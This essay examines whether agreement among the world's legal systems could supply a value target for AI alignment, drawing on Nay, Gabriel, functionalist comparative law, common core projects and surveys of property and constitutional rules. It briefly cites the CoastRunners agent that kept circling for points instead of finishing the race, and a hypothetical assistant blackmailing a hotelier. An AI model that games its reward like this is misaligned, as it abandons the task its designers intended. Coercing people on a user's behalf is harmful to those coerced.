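# Can Cross-Cultural Legal Convergence Supply a Value Target for AI Alignment?

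## What would it mean to align an AI with what legal systems share?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act on the values or instructions it ought to act on. An example from legal scholar Jack Boeglin's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) shows why this takes more than obedience. A user tells an AI assistant to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a night in May 2027. Speedway is hosting the Indianapolis 500 motor race that day, and the highest-rated hotel with an available room charges $1,000. Whether the assistant should book it or find an equally good and much cheaper room in neighbouring Indianapolis depends on whether the user is coming for the race and how much they would pay to avoid the crowds. But whatever the user wants, the assistant should not get a cheap room by blackmailing the hotelier or harassing other guests into cancelling.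 The user's wishes do not explain why these methods are wrong, so the explanation has to come from some wider set of values, which somebody has to choose.

### The technical problem and the normative one

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits alignment into two parts. The technical part is getting values into a system so that it reliably acts on them. Engineers can fail at this even when they know exactly what they want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that had learned to maximise its score kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. The normative part is deciding which values to put in. Even if a system reliably acted on whatever values it was given, somebody would still have to choose them.

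The answer to the normative question is a value target, which states the values that designers want an AI system to act on, as distinct from the training that makes it do so. Gabriel lists several candidates: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have if they were better informed, their interests, or a set of moral values. These can easily conflict. A system that carried out King Midas's instruction to the letter, for example, would have served neither his intentions nor his interests.

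Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that the two parts are independent and engineers could solve the technical one now and add the values later. Reinforcement learning, the method he had in mind, trains a system to maximise a numerical reward over time. That suits moral theories which tell people to maximise something, most obviously utilitarianism, better than theories of rights that no total of benefits may override. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adds a more practical reason: targets differ in the cost and reliability of the data that engineers can get for them. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, finds the split between technical and normative work common and convenient, but argues that it hides how much each affects the other.

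Law comes with an enormous quantity of text, and developers already steer their systems partly with written documents. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. A company writes a "constitution" or "model specification", people and other AI systems judge outputs against it during training, and some systems can consult the document and reason about it before they answer. Engineers can therefore use a target written in plain language. Kolt and colleagues are troubled that private companies decide which principles go in, often without saying why, and that the public has little part in the decision. Recognising that the problem is partly normative doesn't help much here because, as *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out, it provides no way of deciding which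 values should guide a system or why those should come first.

### Why some researchers look to law

John Nay, a researcher in computational law, argues in *Law Informs Code* (2023) that the target should be "democratically endorsed law". He separates two jobs. The first is to align an AI with the person or small group it serves, for which he looks to contracts and to standards such as fiduciary duty, the obligation of a trustee or adviser to act in a client's interest. The second is to align it with everybody else. Serving a client well can make things worse for the rest of society, for instance if the client is powerful and wants something harmful. For this second job, Nay turns to public law, roughly the law that governs people's relations with the state and the community, as a continually updated record of what a society does not want done.

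Nay compares that record with three other sources of values: surveys, collections of situations that paid workers have labelled ethical or unethical, and the beliefs of AI developers. He argues that legislation, unlike these sources, has an authoritative way of combining many people's preferences into one result. He draws on the legal theorist Richard McAdams, who holds that legislators risk their jobs when they misjudge public opinion, so a statute works as a kind of weighted average of the polls they relied on. Actual polls focus on mainstream issues, seldom cover local questions, and give results that change with the wording. A ban on using a mobile phone while driving, by contrast, reveals a belief about which risks are worth taking.

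Nay argues that moral philosophy is no better a target, because no ethical theory is both widely accepted and precise enough to build from. Philosophers have no courts to settle how a theory applies and no agreed procedure for revising it, whereas legislatures regularly amend statutes. Nay adds that companies have a reason to deploy a law-abiding system, since they want to avoid liability, but may not have the same reason to deploy a highly moral one.

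Nay concedes that law reflects the history of political power in a society and is not a perfect sum of its members' values. He also grants that some laws carry no moral message, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on. A more serious problem is that his best argument relies on incentives that exist only where voters can dismiss lawmakers. Nay acknowledges that his approach presupposes democracy, and he recommends spreading democracy so that AI systems will have more democratic law to learn from.

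Other writers differ on how closely law tracks values. Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, treats democratic law and consensus ethics as essentially equivalent, since people invent and negotiate both for the good of individuals and the group. Boeglin sees a looser link. He thinks an AI could learn from law that it must not ram a slow driver or assassinate a politician who stands in the way of reform. But law is much clearer about what to avoid than about what to pursue, and it often allows several ways out of a moral dilemma without ranking them. Boeglin seems closer to the truth, because a great deal of legal conduct is still unethical.

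Work of this kind now has a name. Legal alignment is the research field that designs AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods, and Kolt and colleagues divide it into three pathways:

- **Law as normative content.** The substance of legal rules serves as the target. A coding agent that builds a website, for example, checks the licences on the images it uses and leaves out what it has no permission to copy.
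- **Law as a method of reasoning.** The system borrows lawyers' techniques for reading unclear rules. If its instructions tell it to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to unmask an anonymous account, it looks at similar past cases and at the purpose of the instruction.
- **Law as a blueprint for institutions.** Designers copy legal structures. An assistant that handles a user's money stays within the authority the user gave it and avoids conflicts of interest, as the law of agency requires of human agents.

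A proposal to align AI with what legal systems share belongs to the pathway of normative content, but the fit is slightly awkward. Kolt and colleagues mostly have compliance in mind, where the system obeys the rules that would bind a human in its position. This sets a lower bound on acceptable conduct, to which other approaches can add. An AI that follows French copyright law because it is operating in France is complying in this sense. A developer who compares French, Indian and Iranian law to find out what all three protect is instead using those laws as evidence of something beyond the laws themselves.

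### Whose law?

Reading them side by side matters because laws differ both in content and in what counts as a source of law. Comparative lawyers sort legal systems into families. In civil law systems, such as those of France, Germany and Japan, judges work mainly from codes enacted by a legislature. In common law systems, such as those of England and most of the United States, judges must follow both statutes and the earlier decisions of higher courts. Religious law, such as Islamic and Jewish law, takes its rules from sacred texts and the scholars who interpret them. Customary law consists of practices, often unwritten, that a community treats as binding. Many countries mix these systems. Nigerian courts, for example, apply common law, Islamic law and customary law.

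So a developer who decides to use law as a value target must still choose whose law to use. Boeglin writes that one advantage of law over philosophy is that courts must eventually answer the questions put to them, even one like the trolley problem, which asks whether someone may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. But he grants that different jurisdictions might answer it differently. Kolt and colleagues list places whose law might apply to an AI system, including where its servers, its developer, its user and the people its actions affect are located. They leave open who has the authority to choose among them.

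They also say that a well-aligned AI must refuse to give effect to wicked laws, such as those that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. To refuse, it needs a standard from outside the legal system in question. They mention international human rights as one possibility, and agreement among legal systems looks like another. This idea is attractive because if the laws of many unlike societies prohibit an act, a developer who forbids it has not taken one society's side against another, and a single cruel statute will stand out as an exception. The idea appeared almost as soon as Nay's argument did.

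Nay published a short version in September 2022, *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Law as Data*, and the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied to it online. Miller liked the approach but thought that the law of many cultures contains values that people elsewhere find objectionable. He thought an AI that followed Islamic law in full would fit badly with secular Western law, and that Americans and Chinese might dislike each other's laws. He suggested looking for cross-cultural universals in legal systems as common ground for human values, and expected to find them more easily in contract, property and commercial law than in the law of sex, marriage, family and religion. A quick search had turned up no good reference on such universals, but he pointed to work on the evolutionary psychology of crime. Nay answered that research on these universals, and on which areas of law overlap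 most, would be very interesting.

Nay's longer article then mentioned the idea briefly in its conclusion, as a topic for future research. Nay writes there that the article covers United States law, that the approach needs to extend to the rest of the world, and that the evolutionary psychology of law might help to identify "cross-cultural universals in legal systems". A later version, *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* (Nay, 2025), repeats the sentence in its conclusion, again as a topic for future research.

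Miller raised another worry in the same exchange, and it counts against his own suggestion. Law tends to cover situations in which people's interests conflict. Some values may be so obvious to everyone that they rarely cause conflict, and these might be missing from law. Friendship is a plausible example, since nearly everybody wants it and statutes barely cover it. Nay agreed, and saw this as a reason to combine law with other sources of values. The problem is worse for a target made of shared law than for one made of a single country's law, because comparing legal systems also removes whatever societies disagree about. If Miller is right, law already omits much of what they agree about most. What remains may be a useful list of prohibitions, but it would be a poor description of human values.

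### Four levels of agreement

Saying that two legal systems "agree" can mean that they face the same problem, reach the same outcome in a given case, have the same rule, or have the same reason for the rule. Agreement at one level does not imply agreement at the next.

Suppose that in each of two countries someone sells a used car, knowing that its brakes are bad, and does not tell the buyer. Both countries face the same problem, that sellers know more about their goods than buyers do, and both reach the same outcome, a refund for the buyer. But their rules may differ. One country may require sellers to disclose the defects they know of, while the other makes sellers guarantee their goods against hidden defects, whether or not they knew of them. If the seller had not known about the brakes, the outcomes would differ, because only the guarantee would protect the buyer.

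Now suppose both countries adopt the duty to disclose. One does so because its people regard deceit as a sin, the other because buyers who fear deceit stop buying. The first country's reason would also apply to a lie that harmed nobody, but the second's would not.

Functionalist comparative lawyers, who compare laws by the social problem they address rather than by their wording, look mainly for agreement about problems and outcomes. Values are closer to the reasons for those outcomes. If legal systems reach the same result for different reasons, a developer still has to choose among the reasons. An AI system will also meet cases that no legislature foresaw, and it can't work out from a list of outcomes in old cases which features of a new one matter. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) makes a related point about the law of a single country. To follow the spirit of a law, a system must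 infer its purpose, and that task "collapses back into value alignment".

### The proposal as a chain of claims

The proposal makes four claims. First, legal systems are comparable, so it makes sense to say that a French code and an unwritten custom among herders agree or disagree. Second, legal systems agree on a good number of matters. Third, that agreement reflects values shared by the people living under those laws, and is not merely the result of conquest, copying or the convenience of rulers. Fourth, those shared values should guide an AI system.

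Each claim depends on the ones before it but needs its own support. A complete list of common rules, for example, would not show where the rules came from. The final claim, unlike the others, says what ought to be the case, which no survey of laws can establish alone. Gabriel warns that nobody can work out what an AI ought to do simply by studying what people do or believe, since people could be mistaken. The warning applies equally to the laws they enact.

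## How do functionalists decide that two legal systems agree?

A French code and an unwritten custom among herders share no terms, so comparing their wording shows only differences. Functionalists instead start from a social problem, an approach known as the functional method. In 1924 the jurist Ernst Rabel suggested that comparative lawyers focus on the function of a legal institution, meaning any settled legal arrangement, such as marriage, ownership or liability for accidents. Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz developed the idea in a short chapter of their textbook *An Introduction to Comparative Law*, first published in German around 1970. In *The Functional Method of Comparative Law* (2006), the legal scholar Ralf Michaels notes that supporters and opponents alike still treat that chapter as the standard text.

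Veigel (2021) observes in *Die funktionale Methode bei der Rechtsvergleichung* that neither Rabel nor Zweigert and Kötz set out a precise research strategy. Rabel wanted to solve practical problems, and Zweigert and Kötz approvingly quoted a remark that sciences which busy themselves with their own methodology are sick. Brand argues in *Conceptual Comparisons* that functionalism dominates the field only because comparatists lack an alternative. Even without a precise strategy, functionalist work follows a recognisable sequence of steps.

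### From a problem to a neutral rule

A comparatist begins by stating a problem without using the legal vocabulary of any system. To compare how two countries protect widows and widowers, it would be better to ask what a person has to live on after their spouse dies than what share of the estate they inherit. A comparatist who asks only about inheritance may find a generous share in one country and almost nothing in the other, and miss protection that comes from elsewhere in the law. Michaels points out that some systems protect the survivor through family law instead, for example by treating half of what the couple owned as already belonging to the survivor.

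The comparatist then finds out what each country does about the problem. Besides statutes and judgments, functionalists look at how officials behave and at arrangements outside the law. Michaels gives the example of a 1980s trade dispute in which European governments complained that Japan was stopping its semiconductor companies from exporting below certain prices, and Japan replied that it was only monitoring them. The panel that heard the case decided that the label did not matter. Japanese companies treated even non-binding government measures as binding, so the monitoring worked as a restriction.

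The two countries are comparable because they share a problem. Comparatists call this shared problem the *tertium comparationis*, Latin for the third element in a comparison. An inheritance rule and a marital property rule, for example, may have little in common except that both affect what a surviving spouse receives. The comparatist Arthur von Mehren treats convergence at this functional level as the criterion of comparability. Functionalists call institutions that address the same problem functional equivalents.

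After defining the problem, the comparatist compares outcomes, in this case how much the same widow would have in each country. Finally, the comparatist restates the result in terms that belong to neither system. Zweigert wanted comparatists to build a system with its own "special syntax and vocabulary" for this purpose, because a summary in one country's legal terms would make the other country's law look like a defective copy.

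### Who owns the painting?

The transfer of ownership shows the method at its best. In some legal systems, such as the French, a buyer becomes the owner of goods as soon as buyer and seller agree. In others, such as the German, the seller must also hand the goods over. On paper, the systems disagree about something as basic as when a thing changes owner.

Suppose Anna sells a painting to Ben, who pays for it but leaves it at her house. If Anna then refuses to hand it over, Ben can get it in either kind of system. Where consent is enough to transfer ownership, he claims the painting as its owner, and where the law requires delivery, he enforces the contract. Now suppose Anna sells the painting again, to Carla, who knows nothing about Ben and takes it home. Carla keeps it in either system. A court in a delivery system reasons that she was the first buyer to receive it, while a court in a consent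 system relies on a special protection for innocent buyers who have taken possession.

Michaels finds the answers to such cases remarkably similar, and he sums them up in three rules:

1. Between seller and buyer, ownership passes by consent alone.
2. As far as third parties are concerned, it passes when the buyer takes possession.
3. A third party who knows about the sale must accept that ownership has passed between seller and buyer under rule 1.

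If Carla had known about Ben, rule 3 would count against her. Michaels thinks these rules describe the legal systems better than the systems' own rules do.

Findings like this make legal convergence look promising as a source of values, because the two systems agree about who gets the painting even though their doctrines conflict. But no legislature enacted the three rules. A comparatist wrote them to fit the results, and people could support them for different reasons. One person might think that Anna ought to keep her word and Carla ought not to suffer for trusting appearances, while another might care only that goods change hands cheaply.

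### Equivalent for one purpose

Agreement is harder to judge in the case of accidents. If a careless driver injures a pedestrian in England, the pedestrian can sue under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. New Zealand relies on an insurance system instead. Both countries compensate accident victims, so their institutions are functionally equivalent in that respect.

English law and the New Zealand system both compensate accident victims, but they differ in almost every other respect. Michaels says they have different effects on how carefully people drive, how readily people sue, how much they rely on public support, and whether a country employs more judges or more insurers. In his view, the New Zealand system is arguably better at compensation because it costs less to run, and English law is arguably better at deterring carelessness. But New Zealand can also deter careless drivers by prosecuting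 them, so a fair comparison has to include criminal law and the cost of criminal courts, and it soon expands to cover both legal systems as a whole.

Michaels therefore insists that functional equivalence is not similarity. He borrows a notation from the philosopher Ernst Cassirer. In simplified form, *a* is a problem, *x* is a legal system and *y* is the institution with which that system responds to the problem. English law is then (*a*, *x*₁, *y*₁) and New Zealand law is (*a*, *x*₂, *y*₂). The problem *a* is the same in both, but *y*₁ and *y*₂ need not be equal. Calling tort law and insurance "really" the same would ignore the fact that each country chose one and rejected the other.

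Those choices matter a great deal to anyone looking for values. If a developer recorded only what England and New Zealand have in common here, an AI system would learn that injured people should receive money, but not whether the careless driver personally owes them anything, which is a large part of arguments about blame. The problem is starker in family law. Michaels reports that Western courts have become more willing to recognise Islamic divorces in which one spouse repudiates the other, because a Western divorce can also go through against one spouse's will. The two are equivalent as ways of ending a marriage, but whether a wife has the same power to end it as her husband is a separate and arguably more revealing question.

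### The presumption of similarity

Zweigert proposed that comparatists work from a presumption of similarity, the assumption that different legal systems solve the same practical problems in similar ways. He reasoned that societies have similar needs that they must meet to survive. A comparatist who finds no equivalent in a foreign system should therefore doubt their own research before concluding that the foreign law has a gap. Zweigert and Kötz advise checking whether the original question was "purely functional" and whether the search was wide enough.

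Michaels remarks that perhaps no statement in the history of comparative law has attracted more criticism than Zweigert's presumption of similarity. Some critics object that comparatists should not favour similarity over difference, and others that legal systems look similar only after the comparatist strips away the cultural detail. The objection most relevant to a value target draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. A comparatist who follows Zweigert will have trouble refuting the presumption, because he treats every apparent counterexample as a reason to keep looking.

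Zweigert's instruction to search more widely is sensible, because a wider search can uncover evidence that the first one missed. A comparatist who finds no provision for widows in inheritance law, for example, may find it in family law. His instruction to reword the question is riskier, because a comparatist can keep rewording it until the answers match. Agreement that appears only after the fifth version of a question is weaker evidence than agreement that appears after the first.

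Michaels defends the presumption partly on historical grounds. Zweigert was writing after a war that people had fought in the name of insurmountable differences, and ordinary lawyers of the time tended to presume that foreign law was different. Michaels's main defence is logical. If comparatists can compare only institutions that answer the same problem, any two they compare must be alike in that respect. The presumption is therefore nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show whether the institutions are alike in any other way.

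This answers the charge of naivety but leaves the presumption with very little content, only the claim that a society with a given problem must also have some institution that answers it. That claim could be false. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that some institutions serve no function or do harm, and that only empirical research can show which ones. A society's survival does not prove that each of its laws helped.

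Some comparatists, including Zweigert, made the presumption easier to defend by limiting it to societies at similar stages of development and to relatively value-neutral areas of law. Michaels observes that this makes problems universal only by excluding those that are not. The restriction is especially awkward for AI alignment because a presumption limited to value-neutral law cannot help with sex, family and religion, where Geoffrey Miller thought universals would be hardest to find.

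### Seven kinds of functionalism

According to Michaels, functionalists believed that similar results revealed shared values because they were mixing several incompatible theories. He distinguishes seven, which come from philosophy, sociology and law. They relate institutions to problems in different ways, so the same result in two societies would mean something different under each theory.

| Kind of functionalism | Central idea | What a shared result would suggest |
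|---|---|---|
| Finalism | Laws have natural purposes, and a problem contains its own correct solution | There is a correct solution, and both societies have found it |
| Adaptionism | Institutions evolve to meet social needs, and the best adapted survive | Both societies faced similar pressures |
| Classical functionalism | An institution's usefulness to society helps to explain why it lasts, whatever its makers intended | Both societies have the same need |
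| Instrumentalism | Lawmakers use law as a tool to bring about chosen effects | Both sets of lawmakers wanted the same effect |
| Refined functionalism | Researchers must test whether an institution has a function at all | Very little, until somebody has tested it |
| Epistemological functionalism | Researchers understand things through their relations, not through some inner essence | The researcher has identified a relation worth studying |
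| Equivalence functionalism | An institution is one possible response to a problem among several | For this problem, either institution would do |

Only finalism leads directly from agreement to a moral conclusion. Josef Esser and James Gordley, comparatists influenced by Aristotle, held views of this kind and thought that legal systems which reach similar solutions by different routes point towards universal principles. Other functionalists rejected the philosophy but kept the conclusion. Michaels describes their strong faith that the similarities they find prove "deeper universal values", even though they say elsewhere that they study objective social needs.

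Michaels bases his own version on equivalence functionalism, which he takes mainly from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. On this view, a society can solve a given problem in several ways, and it picks one. Michaels regards this as the most robust of the seven theories, but it is also among the least useful to anyone hoping to infer values from legal agreement.

### Who decides what the problem is?

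Every version of the method depends on a shared problem, and such problems are hard to identify. Tort law might exist to deter wrongdoing, to compensate victims or to express certain values, and Michaels adds that it might not work well for any purpose. Very general problems, such as how a society survives, are common to everyone but too vague for comparing laws. Specific ones often depend on how a society is organised; a country without capital markets, for example, has no need to protect shareholders.

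Michaels's solution is that comparatists construct problems instead of finding them. They need not prove that a problem exists or that an institution responds to it, as long as they make the connection plausible as a way of understanding the law. He admits that this reasoning is circular, because comparatists infer a common problem from similar results and then use the problem to explain what the institutions are for. But he thinks the circularity is harmless in an interpretive discipline. Readers reason in a similar circle when they use a book's sentences to understand the whole book and the whole book to understand each sentence.

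This seems right as a defence of interpretation. A French lawyer who learns that other countries compensate accident victims without lawsuits sees French tort law differently, and that insight does not depend on whether compensation is a problem "out there" in the world. But a value target needs more, because the point of comparing many legal systems was to find something that holds regardless of who compares them. A comparatist who is free to choose the problem can create agreement by choosing a vague one. If one country executes people for abandoning the official religion and another protects their right to abandon it, both have a way of managing religious disagreement, and a determined functionalist could list their laws as equivalents.

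Still, constructing a question does not mean constructing its answer, just as inventing the metre did not determine the height of Everest. Once a comparatist has asked whether Carla may keep the painting, courts in a given country either let her keep it or do not, and the answers could have differed. So the method can find real regularities in outcomes, provided that the comparatist fixes the question before seeing the answers and reports the countries that do not fit. Zweigert's advice to check the wording again works against these conditions.

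### Putting the same case to everyone

The best-known attempts to set the questions in advance are the common core projects. Rudolf Schlesinger, a professor at Cornell Law School, started the first in 1957 to find out how different legal systems decide whether two people have made a contract. The results appeared in two volumes in 1968. William Whitford's (1970) review of the work, also titled *Formation of Contracts*, describes the procedure.

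Schlesinger wrote working papers that described specific situations, mostly taken from reported cases. Reporters for each legal system wrote how its courts would decide each situation and on what doctrinal basis. They then met at Cornell for three sessions of two to four months each, compared their reports and drafted joint statements of the similarities and differences, which every participant endorsed. After the discussion, the reporters revised the national reports to reflect it. The project covered 26 topics and gave full treatment to ten systems: the United States, England, France, Germany, Switzerland, Austria, India, Italy, Poland and South Africa.

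Asking about cases revealed agreement that asking about doctrine would have missed. In some countries a person who makes an offer can normally withdraw it until the other side accepts, while in others the offer is normally binding for a time. Mauro Bussani (2022), in *European Administrative Law*, points out that the difference is smaller once one also considers when an acceptance takes effect. In English law, for instance, a posted acceptance takes effect when it is sent, so a withdrawal that arrives later is too late. Bussani concludes that courts in countries with revocable offers respond to the same concerns that make offers irrevocable elsewhere. Whitford is more cautious. He agrees that every system balances the two sides' interests, but he thinks the remaining differences could be important and might reflect different secondary goals. The project made no concerted effort to investigate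 either possibility.

Whitford had other doubts about the evidence. Each system had only one reporter per topic, even where its own lawyers disagreed. Two reporters on English law, writing on different topics, gave conflicting accounts of the same 1891 decision. The reporter for South Africa had trained in Germany and taught in Australia. The reporter for Poland had lived abroad since the communist takeover and mostly quoted the civil code.

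In Poland's case, it was also unclear whether the systems shared a problem at all. Many Polish contracts were between state-owned enterprises, and state arbitrators, who usually had no legal training, settled the disputes. The project's members decided that communist and capitalist contract law were comparable, partly because the codes used similar words and partly because state enterprises were starting to make decisions more like private firms. Whitford was not convinced, and similar wording is an odd reason for a project meant to look past wording.

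A successor project on European contract, tort and property law began in 1993 at Trento, Italy, under Bussani and Ugo Mattei. It has since involved more than three hundred scholars. In *The Trento Common Core Project*, a speech from the project's early days, Mattei and Bussani (1995) called common core research a "hunt for analogies hidden by formal differences". They said they wanted to map European law as it was, without pushing it towards uniformity.

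The founders drew on the comparatist Rodolfo Sacco, who argued that the law of a country is not a single consistent body of rules. Statutes, judgments, scholars' definitions and the reasons that judges give are separate elements, which he called legal formants, and they often conflict. Trento reporters therefore answer each hypothetical case at three levels:

- **Operative rules:** how the courts would decide the case, and whether statutes and scholars agree with them.
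- **Descriptive formants:** the reasons that lawyers feel obliged to give for that result.
- **Metalegal formants:** policy, economic conditions, social values, the organisation of the courts and anything else that affects the result.

Separating the levels shows that two systems can have similar rules but different outcomes, or the reverse, so comparing only the texts can mislead. The French and Italian civil codes have similar provisions on parents' liability for harm their children cause, but Bussani notes that French courts enforce theirs much more strictly. Germany and Austria have different rules on compensation for purely financial loss but reach largely similar outcomes.

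Critics of the Trento project say that the editors who write the hypothetical cases steer reporters towards convergent answers. Bussani replies that the questionnaires constrain reporters but cannot suppress their beliefs and schools of thought, which enrich the answers. This reply is only partly convincing because, although reporters can still disagree, the editors still choose the cases, and a different selection might have produced more disagreement.

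### Factual or functional?

Michaels calls the method of these projects factual, though many people describe it as functional. Giving everyone the same case shows that legal systems reach similar results, but not whether the similarity is an accident or how the results relate to the society around them. He also objects that such projects count only disputes as problems and only court decisions as solutions. A country that pays accident victims without litigation might seem to do nothing for them if we looked only at its court cases.

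The Trento questionnaires partly meet this objection, because editors must ask about circumstances outside private law. Bussani gives the example of whether a country has comprehensive health insurance, which affects how much an injured person needs to recover in damages. But the inquiry still starts from a lawsuit, so it will tend to miss problems that people rarely take to court.

The factual method's modesty is partly an advantage for a value target. A functionalist has to persuade other people that two institutions address the same problem, whereas a common core researcher can give them the case and ask what the courts would do. Their answer is a prediction that somebody can check.

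### From outcomes to reasons

The two approaches provide evidence for different levels of agreement. The functional method assumes that legal systems face a shared problem, so it cannot prove that they do. It can establish that they reach a common outcome with respect to one function. When functionalists state a common rule, as with the transfer of ownership, the rule is their own summary and may not match the rule that either country's judges apply.

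The Cornell procedure can establish common outcomes in particular disputes, within the limits of one reporter's knowledge of each system. Because reporters also gave the doctrinal basis for each result, it can sometimes establish a common rule. It provides little evidence of shared reasons. Whitford considers the argument that a rule kept by every trading economy must serve purposes they all share, because people would otherwise have demanded a change. He rejects it because American studies had found that businesspeople who dislike a rule of contract law often don't try to change it and instead settle their disputes informally under different rules. A law can therefore survive in many countries without reflecting what the people subject to it want.

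The Trento project comes closest to comparing reasons, since its reporters must explain how lawyers justify a result and which policies and social values influence it. If reporters from dissimilar countries gave the same justification for the same result, that would be better evidence of a shared value than any number of matching outcomes. But these are the justifications lawyers feel obliged to give. A reporter may know which argument would persuade a court in Rome or Vienna without knowing whether it would persuade the people who live there.

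## Which rules do legal systems share, and did they reach them independently?

Schlesinger's contract project covered only ten legal systems in full, because each one needed a lawyer who knew it well. Surveys of legal texts can cover more than a hundred. In these surveys, researchers answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each country's codes or constitution, such as whether the text protects freedom of religion. The drawback is that matching answers from two countries, while evidence of a shared rule, are only weak evidence of shared outcomes or reasons.

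### The ban on killing

The prohibition of homicide is the most obvious candidate for a legal universal, meaning a rule found in the law of every known society, or nearly every one. *Is the Prohibition of Homicide Universal?* (Mikhail 2009) examines the question using comparative criminal law. It is better to ask whether the law forbids one person to kill another intentionally, and which excuses it accepts, than to ask whether every country forbids murder. "Murder" means wrongful killing, so the second question shows only that every country forbids the killings it considers wrongful.

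Agreement remains very wide even then. Criminal law in every country treats deliberate killing as one of the gravest offences and accepts only narrow justifications, such as self-defence. The shared rule has gaps, because countries disagree about some of the justifications and most criminal codes don't mention killing in war. But it still requires a justification for killing, which most acts don't need, and no country accepts dislike of a neighbour as one.

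### Property law in 136 jurisdictions

Property law has many more rules to compare. *Drawing the Legal Family Tree* (Chang, Garoupa and Wells 2020) turns 108 property doctrines into 170 yes-or-no questions and records the answers for 129 jurisdictions, or territories with their own law (Scotland counts separately from England). One question is whether somebody who occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner.

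Algorithms then grouped the jurisdictions by similarity. The main division was between a very large group with French-inspired property law and all the others, not the familiar one between common law and civil law. East Asian jurisdictions did not form a group.

In *Property Law around the World*, Chang (2023) expanded the list to 279 variables. He began with 156 jurisdictions but excluded 20 for which he found very few rules, because his coding could not distinguish a missing rule from missing information. For the other 136, he measured the distance between two jurisdictions as the share of variables on which they differ, so two that match on 200 of the 279 variables are 0.28 apart. Chang puts the greatest distance between any two jurisdictions at no more than 0.35. This may be slightly too low for some pairs, because his method joins groups at their average distance.

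Some of the agreement on at least 65% of property law comes from doctrines that neither country has, because two countries that both lack a doctrine count as agreeing about it. Chang suspects that these shared gaps help explain one of his odder groups, which contains Russia, North Korea and the Scandinavian countries. He based his questions mainly on Western European, East Asian and American law, and many of the doctrines he asked about don't exist in that group.

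A correlation coefficient is a more cautious measure because it allows for matches that would occur by chance. It runs from −1, when two countries give opposite answers to everything, through 0, when they match no more often than chance would predict, to 1, when all their answers are the same. *Do Legal Origins Predict Legal Substance?* (Bradford, Chang and colleagues, 2020) calculates it for all 4,095 pairs of 91 countries, using the earlier list of 170 variables. Albania and Vietnam give the same answer on 121 of the 170, or 71%, but their correlation is only 0.45. The average for all pairs is 0.30, with nearly every pair at least somewhat alike but few very alike.

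Only one of Chang's 279 variables has the same value in all 136 jurisdictions. All 136 have a certain form of co-ownership, in which several people own a thing together. Even this form is missing from 11 of the 20 jurisdictions he set aside, although his sources for those may be incomplete.

Counting just one universal rule in property law understates how much legal systems agree, because researchers who want to sort countries into groups choose questions that divide them. They have no reason to ask whether people may take a neighbour's cow without permission. Chang finds much more agreement on broader matters. Nearly all jurisdictions protect owners against people who deliberately intrude on their property, and nearly all restrict property rights to types that the law already recognises. The amount of agreement researchers find therefore depends on how finely they divide the question, much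 as functionalists can find more agreement by describing a problem more vaguely.

### Rights in national constitutions

Constitutions are easier to compare than property codes because they are shorter and many of them list rights explicitly. In *The Evolution and Ideology of Global Constitutionalism*, Law and Versteeg (2011) coded all 729 constitutions in force in 188 countries between 1946 and 2006 on an index of 60 yes-or-no items, 56 of them substantive rights. The average constitution contained 19 of these rights in 1946 and 33 by 2006, when the most common ones had become nearly universal.

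| Provision | Constitutions containing it in 1946 | In 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression or of the press | 87% | 97% |
| Freedom of religion | 81% | 97% |
| Private property | 81% | 97% |
| Equality | 71% | 97% |
| Protection from arbitrary arrest | 76% | 94% |
| Women's rights | 35% | 91% |

The coding affects these figures in both directions. Law and Versteeg counted a right only if the text stated it fairly explicitly, so a general right to "liberty" did not count as protection from arbitrary arrest. This probably understates agreement. But they also combined related provisions. "Women's rights" includes equal pay and equality between husband and wife, but also special protection for mothers and special working conditions for women. Two constitutions can therefore both count towards the 91% while taking quite different views of what rights women should have.

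Although constitutions have many rights in common, Law and Versteeg found that the average similarity between two constitutions fell slightly, from 0.377 in 1946 to 0.352 in 2006. They measured similarity with the same kind of correlation as above.

Their explanation is that constitutions have been dividing into two camps. They found that two traits account for 90% of the variation in their index: how many rights a constitution contains, and where it falls on a scale from libertarian to statist. Libertarian constitutions mainly protect people from the state, especially from detention and physical harm. Statist ones give the state broad powers and duties, such as providing education and social security. The share of constitutions near the middle of the scale fell from more than 40% in 1946 to only 20% in 2006. Constitutions within each camp have grown more alike, but the two camps have not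 converged.

The shared core therefore leaves out a large and fairly systematic disagreement about what governments owe people and may demand of them. Countries in the same group can also be run very differently. Luxembourg and North Korea both score as statist because their constitutions promise work, rest for workers and free schooling, regardless of what each state does in practice.

### Common problems and common nature

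Whether any of this agreement reflects shared values, as the proposal's third claim requires, depends on why the rules are alike.

Legal systems may share rules because societies face the same problems. Chang and Smith (2019), in *Convergence and Divergence in Systems of Property Law*, make this case with data from 119 jurisdictions. People everywhere spend time and money working out who may use what, bargaining over it and enforcing the result, which economists call transaction costs. Because these costs are similar in every legal system, Chang and Smith predict that the basic structure of property law will become similar across the world, or has been similar for a long time. For example, a simple rule that strangers must keep off a field is useful because a passer-by can obey it without knowing who owns the field or what the owner plans to do with it.

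The broad agreement in Chang's data fits this prediction, but it fits other explanations too. *Understanding Legal Convergence*, a review of Chang's book, objects that the data cover only the law on the books. They could show that lawmakers around the world believed certain rules were efficient, whether or not they were. Lawmakers might have got that belief from European legal thought, which spread with European empires. This objection seems fair, since both explanations predict much the same codes. Even if Chang and Smith are right, their explanation shows only that people everywhere need an easy way to settle who may use a field. People could share this need and still disagree completely about who deserves the field.

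Another possibility is that people everywhere have similar dispositions. If people tend to resent an unprovoked killing, or the theft of something they were holding, then lawmakers who had never heard of one another might ban the same acts. This explanation would be the most helpful for a value target, because it connects the law to what ordinary people feel. But natural dispositions are not necessarily good, since a taste for revenge might be just as natural.

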